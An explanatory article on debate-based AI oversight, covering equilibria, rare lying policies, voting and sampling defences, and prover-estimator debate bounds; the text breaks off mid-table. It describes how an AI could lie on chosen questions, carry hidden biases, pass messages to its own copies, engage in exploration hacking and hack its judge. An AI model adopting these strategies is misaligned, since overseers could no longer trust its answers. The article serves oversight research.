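# Randomized policies that lie with small probability in oversight games

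## Oversight games, honest equilibria and near-optimal training

An oversight game is a training contest for AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Its designers choose the rules and rewards so that answering honestly is a system's best strategy. The most studied example is debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge and the winner gets the reward. In several debate games, a system that plays perfectly will, in theory, tell the truth. But real training only gets close to perfect play, and the resulting system may still lie once in a hundred answers or slant its answers towards some purpose that the reward does not measure.

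### From checking to contest

Developers train current AI systems largely by reinforcement learning. The system produces an answer, a person or a program gives it a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make well-rewarded answers more likely. A program can assign the reward for a mathematics problem with a known solution, or for code with a full set of tests. For much other work, a person, or a model standing in for one, has to judge the answer.

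*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) orders tasks by how well people can demonstrate or judge them. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognize when a machine does them well. Still other tasks produce answers whose flaws are too subtle for the judge to find without help. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent could compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and report only the most surprising one. The agent's paper might look fine, and an expert who read it carefully might still reward it.

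In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it for the approval of a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. The model showed what is usually called reward hacking: its reward kept rising, but its share of correct solutions peaked early and then fell, because it was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

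Irving and colleagues proposed replacing the single check with a debate between two AI agents. Both agents see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one who said the most true and useful things. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one system, the coder, submits a pull request (a bundle of proposed changes to a program) and a second system, the reviewer, attacks it. The reviewer asserts that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer then disputes what an outside library does when it is called in one of those steps. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production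 system runs a different version of the library. The judge now only has to check which version the production system runs, and doesn't need to understand the whole pull request.

Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. An amateur cannot tell whether a professional's move was good, but can count the score once two professionals have played the game out. The full justification of a move is an enormous tree of possible continuations, and a game between strong players follows a single path through it. The debate is needed only during training, and afterwards people can use the coder's answers without it.

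There is now some evidence that this works with real models. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic that argued against each solution before the judge voted, the judge's verdicts tracked the truth for much longer during training. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is modest, and they put more weight on accuracy staying high afterward, since without an answer key nobody can tell when to stop training.

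In early runs of the same experiments without a word limit, however, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, which the judge favored. Kenton and colleagues think hacking the judge is probably the default unless designers restrict the players. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best at a given gap in strength between the overseer and the overseen system, though success rates fell in all four as the overseen system grew stronger. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) also treats exploitation of the judge as an open problem. The discussion below assumes a good enough judge and sound rules, but the difficulty with rare lies remains even then.

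### What it means for honesty to be the best strategy

Suppose a pull request touches two files and the reviewer can examine only one. The coder either submits clean code or plants a flaw in one file, and either way it claims that the change is correct. The judge sides with the coder unless the reviewer shows it a flaw.

A payoff is the number a player receives at the end, here +1 for the coder if it wins and −1 if it loses. The reviewer receives the opposite amount. The two payoffs therefore always add up to zero, which is what makes this a zero-sum game. The coder's payoffs are:

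| Coder | Reviewer examines file 1 | Reviewer examines file 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean code | +1 | +1 |
| Flaw in file 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Flaw in file 2 | +1 | −1 |

A pure strategy is one fixed action, such as always planting the flaw in file 1. A mixed strategy picks among actions at random with set probabilities, such as tossing a coin between the two files. A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most against a given opponent. Against a coder that always uses file 1, the reviewer's best response is to examine file 1. Against a coder that tosses the coin, the reviewer catches half the flaws whichever file it examines, and the coder averages 0.

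A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. For example, it is an equilibrium when the coder writes clean code and the reviewer tosses a coin, because the coder already gets the maximum payoff and the reviewer has nothing to find.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy first, anticipating how the other player will respond after seeing it. If the coder leads, it loses every time by committing to file 1, averages 0 with the coin toss and earns +1 with clean code, so it commits to clean code. The honest value of the game is the expected reward of the honest strategy when the opponent plays its best response, which here is +1.

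In an approximate equilibrium, either player might gain by changing strategy, but by no more than a small amount α, called the shortfall. With α = 0.05, a coder that averages 0.96 when it could have averaged 1 still qualifies, provided the reviewer could not gain more than 0.05 either.

Proposed debate protocols differ in which of these properties they secure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove their result for a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the coder's side commits to a policy first. The coder must commit first because they construct the winning reviewer from the coder's policy. Li and colleagues have since designed a protocol in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. This holds on each individual question, whereas the earlier guarantee held only on average over many questions.

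### Strategies are whole policies

In these games, each row of the table stands for a policy rather than a move in a single debate. A policy is the trained system's complete rule for responding, set by its weights, which gives a probability to every possible answer to every question. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe to use. According to a footnote in the paper, the equilibrium it relies on is between policies, and a policy determines the play in all debates. In the formal model of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a player's set of strategies might be all the language models of a given architecture and size, in which case choosing a strategy means choosing a model.

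The payoff is therefore now an average over all training questions and over the randomness in each debate. A coder that plants a flaw and gets caught loses that debate, but its policy's payoff averages that loss with the results of every other pull request. The coder and the reviewer can share one set of weights, as in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, where a single model played both roles under different prompts.

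### Why training stops near the equilibrium

Irving and colleagues conceded in 2018 that no practical system will reach optimal play. They hoped that near-optimal debaters would still try to be honest, sometimes missing an argument but never trying to mislead. They called this hope "far from a solid argument".

One anticipated difficulty is cycling. Both debaters learn to be honest and to expose lies. With no lies left to expose, they lose that skill, and then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Developers can train against a pool of older opponents to dampen such cycles, but this isn't guaranteed to work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the reviewer several times for each update to the coder, so that the coder always learns against something close to a best response.

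Buhl and colleagues describe further problems that a steadier schedule would not fix. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it can stop at a policy that no small step improves, even though a very different policy would do better. Efficient methods exist for solving games whose strategies fit in a table, but a language model's policies do not fit in one. Rewards that have levelled off are therefore evidence only of a local equilibrium.

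A model may also keep its own training from reaching a near-optimal policy through exploration hacking, in which it avoids trying certain well-rewarded behaviours so that training cannot reinforce them. For instance, a reviewer might never use an effective line of attack, to keep it hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues suggest a partial test, which is to hold the coder fixed, train the reviewer further, and see whether the coder's reward drops. If the reward hardly changes, that is evidence against exploration hacking by the coder. They describe the lack of robust guarantees against exploration hacking as a major gap in their argument.

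So the realistic target is an approximate equilibrium, which comes with a weaker guarantee. The theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues on approximate equilibria limits the share of wrong answers but does not guarantee that it is zero.

### Two gaps

A lie here is a false answer from a system that could have given the correct one. Many wrong answers are failures of ability instead, presumably including most of those that the mathematics model still gave. In the formal results, however, every wrong answer counts as a lie. The lying rate γ is the probability that a policy's answer is a lie, averaged over questions and the policy's randomness.

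The first gap is that rare lies barely reduce the coder's reward. In the two-file example, the coder could submit clean code 99 times out of 100 and otherwise plant a flaw in one of the files, chosen by a coin toss. Clean pull requests earn +1 and flawed ones earn 0 on average, so this policy averages 0.99, compared with 1 for honesty. The reviewer can do no better than examine a file at random. Together, these two policies form an approximate equilibrium for α = 0.01. If training has brought the players only that close to the optimum, the reward doesn't rule this coder out. Even a reviewer that caught every planted flaw would only lower the coder's average to 0.98.

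The stronger guarantee of Li and colleagues does not close this gap. Even if honesty is the best choice on every question, a policy that lies on one question in a hundred will still come close to the best average score. How much this matters depends on which questions it lies about. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, noted in its May 2025 account of its research agenda that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the data. The worst case for safety is a model that chooses where it fails. A coding model with a lying rate of 1% could lie about misspelt log messages or about the code that checks passwords, and its lying rate would be the same.

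The second gap involves no lie. Most coding tasks have many correct solutions, and the reward does not distinguish between them, so the coder has a free choice among them. If someone asks for a function that reads uploaded files, dozens of versions would survive any honest review. A coder could consistently pick the version that leaves the most openings for a later attack, or use the order of its functions to pass a message to another copy of itself. Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, call this the exploitable search problem. Such a coder has a hidden bias, a systematic tilt in how it uses its free choice, which serves a side goal that the reward does not measure.

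Each of its pull requests is correct and earns +1, so its shortfall is exactly zero. Better training would shrink α and remove some of the policies that rarely lie, but this kind of coder can exist even at the exact equilibrium. The argument requires that nobody can show the judge what is wrong with any single pull request. If the reviewer could point to the opening and convince the judge that it mattered, the coder would lose that debate, and its choice would affect its reward. Buhl and colleagues accept that debating whether each output is true may miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, and that catching them may take other methods.

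## Three ways to lie one time in a hundred

Policies that lie 1% of the time on average can distribute their lies differently across questions, repeated askings of the same question, and copies of the model. For example, if a system knows the right answers to a set of yes-or-no questions about code, such as whether a login function rejects expired passwords, it could follow at least three very different policies that lie on one in a hundred of them.

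A coin-flip policy has a 1% chance of lying each time it answers a question, independent of its earlier answers. If someone asks the same question again, the chance of a lie is still 1%.

In a single-draw policy, the 1% chance of lying comes from randomness in training. Random numbers set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so two runs of the same recipe can produce different models. Suppose that 99 runs in 100 produce a model that never lies, and the remaining run produces one that always lies. Any given answer has a 1% chance of being a lie before the run, but once the model is trained, that chance is either zero or 100%.

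A fixed-question policy is deterministic. It always lies on a fixed set of questions, which make up 1% of those it receives, and never lies on the others. The set could have an obvious theme, such as password checks. The overseer's job is harder when the set looks arbitrary, for instance because the model lies whenever some complicated function of the question's wording takes a particular value.

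The formal results on debate fit the fixed-question policy best. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a strategy as a function that returns one answer to each question. Their limit on wrong answers is average-case, so it allows a policy that always fails on the same small set of questions.

Buhl and colleagues also argue for a limit on the error rate. They mention that a fuller version of their argument could use a probability distribution over error rates. This would matter for the single-draw policy, because an error limit of 1% would hold in 99 out of 100 training runs but be far exceeded in the other.

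### The same average reward

Let V be the average reward for honesty, and assume that a lie loses the same reward, c, on every question. The coin-flip policy earns V with probability 99% and V − c with probability 1% on every question. The fixed-question policy earns V on 99% of questions and V − c on the rest. The single-draw policy yields a model that averages V in 99 runs out of 100 and V − c in the other. All three average V − γc, with γ = 0.01. In the game with two files, V and c are both 1, so each policy averages 0.99.

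The equality depends on the assumption about c. If c is lower for some lies than for others, a fixed-question policy can tell only the lies with low c, while a coin-flip policy that lies equally often on every question incurs the average c. A reviewer might also learn which questions a fixed-question policy lies on and focus its attacks on them, unless the choice of questions looks as arbitrary to the reviewer as it does to the overseer.

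For the single-draw policy, 0.99 is an average over training runs, but a developer has only one model, which earns either 1 or 0. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that one can judge whether training succeeded from the average payoff of the prover, the debater who puts forward the answer. A model that always lied would fail that test at once, so the single-draw policy in its pure form is probably the least worrying of the three. It would be more worrying if the draw decided something less visible, such as which 1% of questions the finished model will lie about.

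### Kuhn's theorem and the missing memory

A player in a game with several moves can randomize in two ways, which Maschler, Solan and Zamir explain in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*. In a mixed strategy, the player picks a complete plan at random before play starts and then follows it. In a behaviour strategy, the player randomizes separately at each decision. The single-draw policy is a mixed strategy over two plans, "always tell the truth" and "always lie". The coin-flip policy is a behaviour strategy, and agents that use one "pick a new random seed at every decision point", as *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) puts it.

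Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 when a player can swap a mixed strategy for a behaviour strategy. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, state the result for standard games: every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy if and only if the game has perfect recall. Equivalent strategies give the same probability of reaching each point in the game, whatever the other players do. Perfect recall means that the rules let each player remember every choice she made and everything she knew when she made it.

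The lecture notes *Games in Extensive Form* give a method for converting a single-draw policy into an equivalent behaviour strategy. At each decision, the player considers only the plans that could have led there, and chooses each action with probability equal to the share of their total probability that belongs to plans taking that action. In a single debate, the coder's opening answer is false with probability 1%. The coder can read that answer in the transcript at every later turn. If it was false, only the lying plan could have led there, so the coder defends the lie with certainty. The behaviour strategy therefore randomizes once per debate and then sticks to the result, and it has the same expected payoff as the single-draw policy against any given opponent. This equivalence requires that the coder keep access to what it knew earlier, a condition that could fail if the setup deletes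 its private reasoning between turns.

But a deployed model answers many questions in separate conversations and usually remembers nothing from one to the next. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, count this as imperfect recall, since one agent can be run many times in the same environment without any copy knowing what another knew. If we treat the whole deployment as a single game, Kuhn's condition fails, and the coin-flip and single-draw policies are no longer equivalent.

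A policy without memory, which flips a separate coin for each question, cannot reproduce the single-draw policy even when there are only two questions. The single-draw policy lies on both with probability 1% and on neither with probability 99%, so it never lies on just one. Suppose the policy without memory lies on the first question with probability p and on the second with probability q. To never lie on just one, it needs p(1 − q) and (1 − p)q to both be zero. This happens only when p = q = 0 or p = q = 1, so the policy would lie on both questions with probability 0% or 100%, not 1%.

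The swap also fails in the other direction when the two questions are identical. A complete plan assigns one answer to each situation the player can tell apart, and a copy without memory cannot tell the second question from the first. Every plan therefore gives the same answer both times, so a random choice among plans cannot reproduce the coin-flip policy, which sometimes answers "yes" once and "no" once. *Games in Extensive Form* has a small example of each failure.

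Tewolde and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with a penalty kick. The shooter picks a side before the whistle and again just before kicking, when she has forgotten her first choice. The shot can succeed only if the two choices match. If she tosses a coin each time, she spoils half her shots. She could avoid this by randomly choosing one of two plans in advance, left both times or right both times, but she would then need a way to carry the result from one decision to the next, which Tewolde and colleagues regard as a form of memory. A language model's weights carry the result in this way. If the draw selects a model that always lies, every copy lies without exchanging messages, because all the copies have the same weights.

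Real systems combine the two kinds of randomness. Training draws the weights once, and sampling then draws each answer. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* calls a strategy that randomizes at both stages a behavioural mixture.

### Asking three times

An obvious defence against rare lies is to ask the same question three times in separate conversations and go with the majority. On a yes-or-no question the majority is wrong if two or three of the answers are lies. For a coin-flip policy with lying rate γ, the probability of that is

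3γ²(1 − γ) + γ³ = 3γ² − 2γ³.

At γ = 0.01 this comes to 0.000298, or about one question in 3,400. If the overseer asks five times, it falls to about one in 100,000. When the overseer asks three times, the answers will also disagree on about 3% of questions, and an overseer who sees a split knows that at least one answer was false, but not which one.

Asking the same question three times and taking the majority answer doesn't lower the single-draw policy's error rate. In 99 runs out of 100 all three answers are true, and in the other run all three are lies, so the majority is wrong 1% of the time, averaged over runs. The fixed-question policy's error rate also stays at 1%, because it lies all three times if the question belongs to its set.

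Intermediate policies show where voting stops helping. Each policy below has a lying rate of 1%, concentrated to a different degree:

| Share of questions on which the policy ever lies | Chance of a lie on those questions | Wrong answers after a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.28% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.00% |
| 1.25% | 80% | 1.12% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.00% |

Voting amplifies whatever the policy does more often on a given question, so it removes lies where the policy usually tells the truth and turns true answers into false ones where the policy lies more than half the time. This is why the policy that lies 80% of the time on its chosen questions does slightly worse after the vote than before.

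Other kinds of repetition can catch lies that a plain vote misses. Voting across three models from separate training runs would reduce the single-draw policy's lie rate from 1% to 0.03% if the runs are independent, but it requires training three models. Asking the question in three different wordings would help against a fixed-question policy whose set of questions depends on exact wording, since a reworded question will usually fall outside the set. It would not help if the set depends on meaning, because a model that lies about password checks would still lie about them however the overseer phrases the question.

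Buhl and colleagues include a stricter form of repetition in their plan for an AI system that does research in an isolated datacentre. The developer runs n debates about the finished paper and uses it only if it comes out true in all of them. If each debate independently let a false paper through 10% of the time, three debates would let it through 0.1% of the time. But if debates always miss a certain kind of falsehood, running a hundred is no better than running one. Buhl and colleagues recognize this, and say that a saboteur could succeed only with a paper whose falsehood the reward signal very robustly fails to catch.

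They also reset the system and the datacentre between tasks, because lies that add up across tasks could do more harm than any single lie. They list as an open objection that different runs might still coordinate because they share an underlying system. A reset clears memory and files but leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't remove a fixed set of questions or the result of a single draw.

### When there is no answer to repeat

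Voting works only if separate answers can match. Two honest answers to a yes-or-no question always do, but an overseer who asks three times for a function that reads uploaded files will almost certainly get three different programs. Each program gets one vote, whether all three are correct or one contains a deliberate flaw. *Unexploitable search* gives the example of open-ended advice on which experiments to run first, where a deceptive system could offer sensible suggestions while systematically leaving out what the researchers have overlooked. Three such lists would differ in wording and order whether or not the system was honest.

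The overseer could run all three programs on the same inputs, group them by what they do, and keep one from the largest group. This works for flaws that the inputs trigger, but a program that misbehaves only on one unusual file name will look the same as the honest ones unless somebody tests that name.

Another option is to turn the task back into yes-or-no questions by asking three times whether a given program contains a flaw. The vote then works against a reviewer that decides at random each time whether to lie. It fails if the lies depend on the program, so that the reviewer reliably overlooks one kind of flaw. A coder and a reviewer that share weights could well overlook the same kind of flaw, in which case all three answers would be wrong.

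### Who flips the coin

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A separate program, the sampler, then uses a random number generator to draw one token according to those probabilities. The operator, not the model, runs the sampler and supplies its random numbers.

Prover-estimator debate makes the same division of work an explicit rule. One debater, the estimator, states a probability that the main claim is true. The protocol then uses what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call "trusted randomness" to draw a yes with that probability and a no otherwise, and gives the prover a first reward if the draw matches the prover's answer. If the estimator could make the draw itself, it could state 50% and then always pick the result that hurts the prover.

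A policy cannot control when a coin-flip lie appears. If it lies with 1% probability in each of a thousand conversations, it will tell about ten lies, but the sampler determines which conversations contain them. The policy therefore cannot reserve a lie for the most valuable question or coordinate two copies to lie at the same time. An operator who saves the random seed can replay a conversation and reproduce the lie, but three votes sampled with the same seed count as only one.

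The policy can make the odds of lying depend on the question. The model computes its probabilities from all the text it has, including the instructions, the question and whatever it has already written. It could set the chance of a lie at nearly 0% for log messages and nearly 100% for one kind of password check. The closer those probabilities get to 0% and 100%, the less the outcome depends on random sampling, and at the limit the policy becomes a fixed-question policy. Lies told at chosen moments must take this form at least in part, and a vote cannot remove lies of this form.

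### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Operators can also change how tokens are sampled. Many samplers already discard the least likely tokens and draw only from the rest. Suppose the operator drops every token with a probability below 5%. On a yes-or-no question where "yes" is true, the coin-flip policy gives "yes" a probability of 99% and "no" a probability of 1%. The cut-off removes "no", so the lying rate falls from 1% to zero. This is lower than the vote achieves, and the operator only has to ask once.

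It has no effect on the fixed-question policy or on the always-lying model from an unlucky training run, because both give the false answer a probability near 100% whenever they lie.

Some lies that depend on random sampling survive the cut-off, because it applies to single tokens, whereas a lie is a property of the whole answer. Suppose a model opens its reply with one of ten equally likely words, follows it with another of ten, and then gives its verdict. After one particular pair of opening words it gives the false verdict with near certainty, and after the other 99 pairs it tells the truth. The lying rate is still 10% × 10% = 1%, but no token had a probability below 10%, so the sampler discards nothing. The same thing could happen in code through seven harmless-looking choices, each between two equally likely options, if just one of the 128 combinations leaves the program open to attack.

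Voting catches a lie that depends on the reply's opening words, because three samples will rarely begin with the same pair. A stricter sampling cut-off can make the problem worse by turning a coin-flip policy into a fixed-question policy. If the sampler always takes the most likely token, every reply to a given question opens the same way, so the model either always lies on that question or never does.

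If the developer also uses the cut-off during training, the sampler never produces the discarded lies. The model therefore never loses a debate by telling them, and training does not directly discourage them. They may come back as soon as somebody runs the model without the cut-off.

On open-ended tasks, low probability is a poor sign of a lie. *Unexploitable search* notes that randomness over tokens can increase just because a model varies its variable names, which does not make it safer. Similarly, a sampler that discards unlikely tokens will remove an unusual but harmless variable name and keep a common library call that opens a security hole.

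## What a rare lie costs the policy

If every lie reduces the reward by the same amount c, a policy that lies at rate γ loses γc on average, however it spreads its lies. When lies are rare, γ is small, so the average loss can be large only if c is large. How large c can be depends on the rules of the game.

### One judge, no opponent

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of honest answers and 20% of lies, and the policy receives +1 for each accepted answer and −1 for each rejected one. The average reward is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 for an honest answer and 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 for a lie, so each lie lowers the expected reward by 1.5. A policy that lies 1% of the time averages 0.885, which is 0.015 less than a policy that never lies. If training only gets within 0.02 of the best possible average reward, the policy may still lie up to 0.02/1.5, or about 1.3%, of the time.

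Even a perfect judge, who accepts every honest answer and rejects every lie, only raises c to 2, so a policy that lies 1% of the time loses 0.02. A worse judge can make this loss much smaller. If the judge accepts 80% of lies, c falls to 0.3 and the same policy loses 0.003.

The 20% is also an average over all possible lies, and a policy can choose lies that are more likely to pass. Suppose that on 2% of questions the judge accepts the false answer 90% of the time, perhaps because nobody wrote a test for that part of the code. A lie on these questions earns 0.80, only 0.10 less than an honest answer. A policy that lies on all of them and nowhere else has a lying rate of 2% and loses 0.002, which is less than a seventh of the 0.015 lost by the policy that lies half as often.

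With an opponent in the game, c can depend on how often the policy lies, because the opponent adapts. In a zero-sum game this can only help the policy. A reviewer who knew which pull requests were dishonest could play one strategy against those and another against the rest. It doesn't know, so it has to use a single strategy for both. The loss from lying at rate γ is therefore at most γ times the gap between what an honest policy and an always-lying policy would earn, each against its own best-responding opponent. (If checking costs the opponent something, the game is no longer zero-sum, and a small lying rate can even be the policy's best choice.)

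### Prover-estimator debate, step by step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues have worked out how much lying an approximate equilibrium allows in prover-estimator debate, a protocol they designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a dishonest debater splits an easy question into subclaims so hard that nobody can find the false one.

Their example is a large number, the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in reasonable time. A dishonest debater can still claim that it is prime, divide the possible factors into ten intervals and assert that each contains no factor. In older forms of recursive debate, the opponent must pick the false assertion, but it can only guess. If the debater keeps subdividing the chosen interval, the opponent has to guess right every time.

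In prover-estimator debate, the prover's opponent, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is. Here it can assign each interval a one in ten chance of containing a factor. The prover gets a higher reward only by identifying a wrong probability and saying whether it is too high or too low. The prover cannot do this reliably, because it cannot locate the factor either.

The debate has d rounds of splitting, numbered downwards from d to 1, and a final round 0. It opens with the prover's yes or no to the main question and the trusted random draw from the estimator's probability, which pays the prover 1/ρ^(d+1) if it matches that answer. ρ is the stability parameter, which limits how strongly errors in the subclaims can change the verdict on the main claim. Each splitting round k then goes as follows:

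1. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is an overestimate (−1), approximately correct (0) or an underestimate (+1).
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims. A fixed rule turns their answers into a verdict on the claim.
3. The estimator takes the subclaims in order and states a probability for each, given the answers drawn so far. Trusted randomness draws each answer with the stated probability.
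4. The rule turns the drawn answers into a verdict of 1 (true) or 0 (false). The prover receives 1/ρ^k, times its −1, 0 or +1, times the difference between the verdict and the estimator's earlier probability.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round, along with the probability that the estimator gave it.

In round 0 the claim is small enough for a person to judge. The prover supplies the piece of evidence the claim refers to without seeing the rest of the debate, so it cannot tailor the evidence to the argument. The judge's verdict replaces the drawn verdict, and the reward is at full scale. The estimator's total loss equals the prover's total gain.

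For example, suppose ρ is 2 and there is one splitting round, so the rewards have scales of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The question is whether a login function rejects expired passwords. It does, and the prover says so. If the estimator states 100%, the prover gets 0.25 at the start and nothing afterwards.

If the estimator states 60% instead, the prover's first reward drops by 0.10, to 0.15 on average. The prover answers that 60% is an underestimate and offers three pieces of evidence, all true, with the rule that the main claim holds if at least two of them do. If the estimator admits that all three are true, the verdict is 1 and the prover receives half of 0.4, for a total of 0.35. If the estimator keeps its 60% estimate, it must give the three subclaims probabilities under which the majority fails 40% of the time. Even if it spreads the failures as evenly as possible, it has to put each subclaim's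 chance of being false at about 27%. The prover then gets nothing on average from the splitting round, but it picks a subclaim, the judge confirms it, and the prover receives 0.27, for a total of 0.42. Either way, the estimator would have done better to state 100% at the start.

If the prover had answered no, the estimator could again have stated 100%. The draw would never match the prover's answer, and with honest probabilities in later rounds, the prover would earn nothing there either. So the prover earns 0 for lying and 0.25 for telling the truth. In a debate with d rounds of splitting, telling the truth earns 1/ρ^(d+1).

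The scales must increase each round because the estimator can delay exposure by keeping its probabilities consistent with an early falsehood for many rounds. When it gives in, or the judge rules against it, the prover's reward must outweigh everything the estimator has saved. The drawback is that the reward for answering the main question correctly is the smallest in the game.

### Stability and the correction

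The size of this reward depends on ρ. A way of splitting a claim into subclaims is stable with parameter ρ if, for any e, errors of at most e in the subclaims' probabilities make the verdict wrong with probability at most ρe.

Suppose a proof has ten steps that must all hold, and each fails 1% of the time. The proof then fails nearly 10% of the time if the failures are independent, and exactly 10% if no two steps ever fail together. That is ten times the rate for a single step, so ρ is 10. If a majority vote over ten or more pieces of evidence decides the claim instead, a true claim loses only when more than half of them fail together. If each fails with probability at most e, the chance of that is below 2e, however the failures are correlated, so ρ stays below 2 even with a hundred pieces.

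Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, where researchers drop one study at a time to see whether the conclusion holds. They suggest that later protocols might leave mathematical subclaims to a proof checker and use debate for claims with many sources of support. Their method of stabilizing arguments by voting needs independent evidence, but the protocol doesn't check for independence. Three tests that share a faulty assumption would count as three pieces of evidence but could all mislead in the same way.

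Brown-Cohen and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 16 June 2025, but its main theorem was wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the theorem and introduces this definition of stability. The old definition fixed one error size in advance and considered only estimates that stayed within that error for each subclaim, regardless of the earlier draws. The verdict's probability then had to change by less than ρ times that error, with ρ below 1, so errors had to shrink as they passed from the subclaims up to the main claim.

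The new definition covers errors of every size and uses each subclaim's overall probability before any draws, so it includes coordinated errors. For example, an estimator might put a 5% probability on all the subclaims failing together. If the first draw came out false, it would then treat the next subclaim as certainly false, a case the old definition did not cover. But each subclaim's overall probability is off by only 5%, and so is the verdict's. So ρ cannot be below 1 under the new definition unless the subclaims have no effect on the verdict. Errors may now grow at each level by a factor of at most ρ.

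UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, asks whether the first version used the right notion of stability. It also points out that most real arguments contain at least one unstable step, such as the initial reading of the question, and that a mistake there could invalidate every step that depends on it.

### The two theorems

The first half of Theorem 6.1, completeness, requires two conditions, stability and provability. Provability means that a single prover policy can correctly answer the main question, all the subclaims and the pieces of evidence at the bottom. If each condition fails on at most a share ε of questions, then some honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average in debates on all but a share 2ε of the questions, against any estimator, however powerful.

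The proof generalizes the login example. If the estimator's first probability is off by e, the estimator gains e/ρ^(d+1) on the initial reward. In each later round it can pass the error down to the subclaims, but stability limits how much the error can shrink, and the growing rewards make up for the shrinkage. The estimator therefore ends with a net loss of at least (ρ − 1)e/ρ^(d+1). In the example, this bound was 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.10, and the estimator lost exactly that much by stating 60% and then admitting the truth.

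The second half, soundness, limits what a dishonest prover can earn. For every prover with lying rate γ there is an estimator that holds its average payoff to at most

(1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is an error term that a larger estimator can reduce. This half holds even when the subclaims are unstable or too hard for anyone to answer, which is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability is needed for usefulness but not for safety.

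The soundness proof constructs the estimator, starting with the same probability for every combination of answers. Wherever the prover could detect an average difference between these probabilities and the truth, the construction adjusts them in the direction of that difference. After a limited number of adjustments, the prover can no longer find a usable difference, so its claims of over- and underestimation earn almost nothing. It is left with the initial reward, which it gets about as often as it answers correctly.

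Theorem 6.2 combines the two halves into a limit on lying. It applies to every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with shortfall α in which the prover commits first. The proof takes four steps:

1. By soundness, some estimator would hold the prover to (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The actual estimator is within α of its best response, so the prover earns at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η + α.
2. By completeness, an honest prover would earn at least (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1). This counts the questions on which a condition fails as earning nothing, which a prover can ensure, if it recognizes them, by answering "approximately correct" in every round.
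3. The actual prover is also within α of the best it could do. The honest prover's payoff can therefore exceed its own by at most α, so (1 − 2ε)/ρ^(d+1) is at most (1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1) + η + 2α.
4. Cancelling the common term and multiplying by ρ^(d+1) gives

γ ≤ 2ε + ηρ^(d+1) + 2αρ^(d+1).

If η is ε/ρ^(d+1) and α is smaller than η, the three terms add up to less than 5ε. With ε at 1%, the theorem allows the prover to give wrong answers to almost 5% of questions.

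Even with perfect training and an unlimited estimator, the term 2ε remains, because the honest strategy has no guaranteed advantage where stability or provability fails. The other two terms multiply η and α by ρ^(d+1), so a shortfall that is negligible compared with the largest rewards in the game may still be large compared with the reward for honesty.

### How much lying a given shortfall allows

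Theorem 6.2 gives an upper limit on lying, but that limit could be very loose, since every policy that lies 1% of the time might lose much more than the theorem requires. Brown-Cohen and colleagues do not address whether this is the case, but their two bounds and one feature of the rules are enough to settle the question.

Take questions on which the conditions always hold. A prover answers a share γ of them falsely and plays the honest strategy on the rest. After each lie it answers 0, "approximately correct", in every later round. These rounds then pay exactly nothing, whatever the estimator does, because the reward is multiplied by 0. The initial reward is never negative. So the prover earns at least 0 on each question where it lies and at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on the others, which makes its average at least

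(1 − γ)/ρ^(d+1).

By soundness, no prover can earn more than 1/ρ^(d+1) + η against a best-responding estimator. The lying prover's shortfall is therefore at most

γ/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Even an estimator that could identify every lie could not increase the penalty for lying. Removing the option to answer 0 would hardly help, because claiming that the estimator's probability is too high or too low earns nothing on average when the estimator states true probabilities.

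For a debate with five rounds of splitting, leaving η aside, the figures are as follows:

| ρ | Most that one lie can cost (1/ρ⁶) | Most that a 1% lying rate can cost | Debates of order ρ⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
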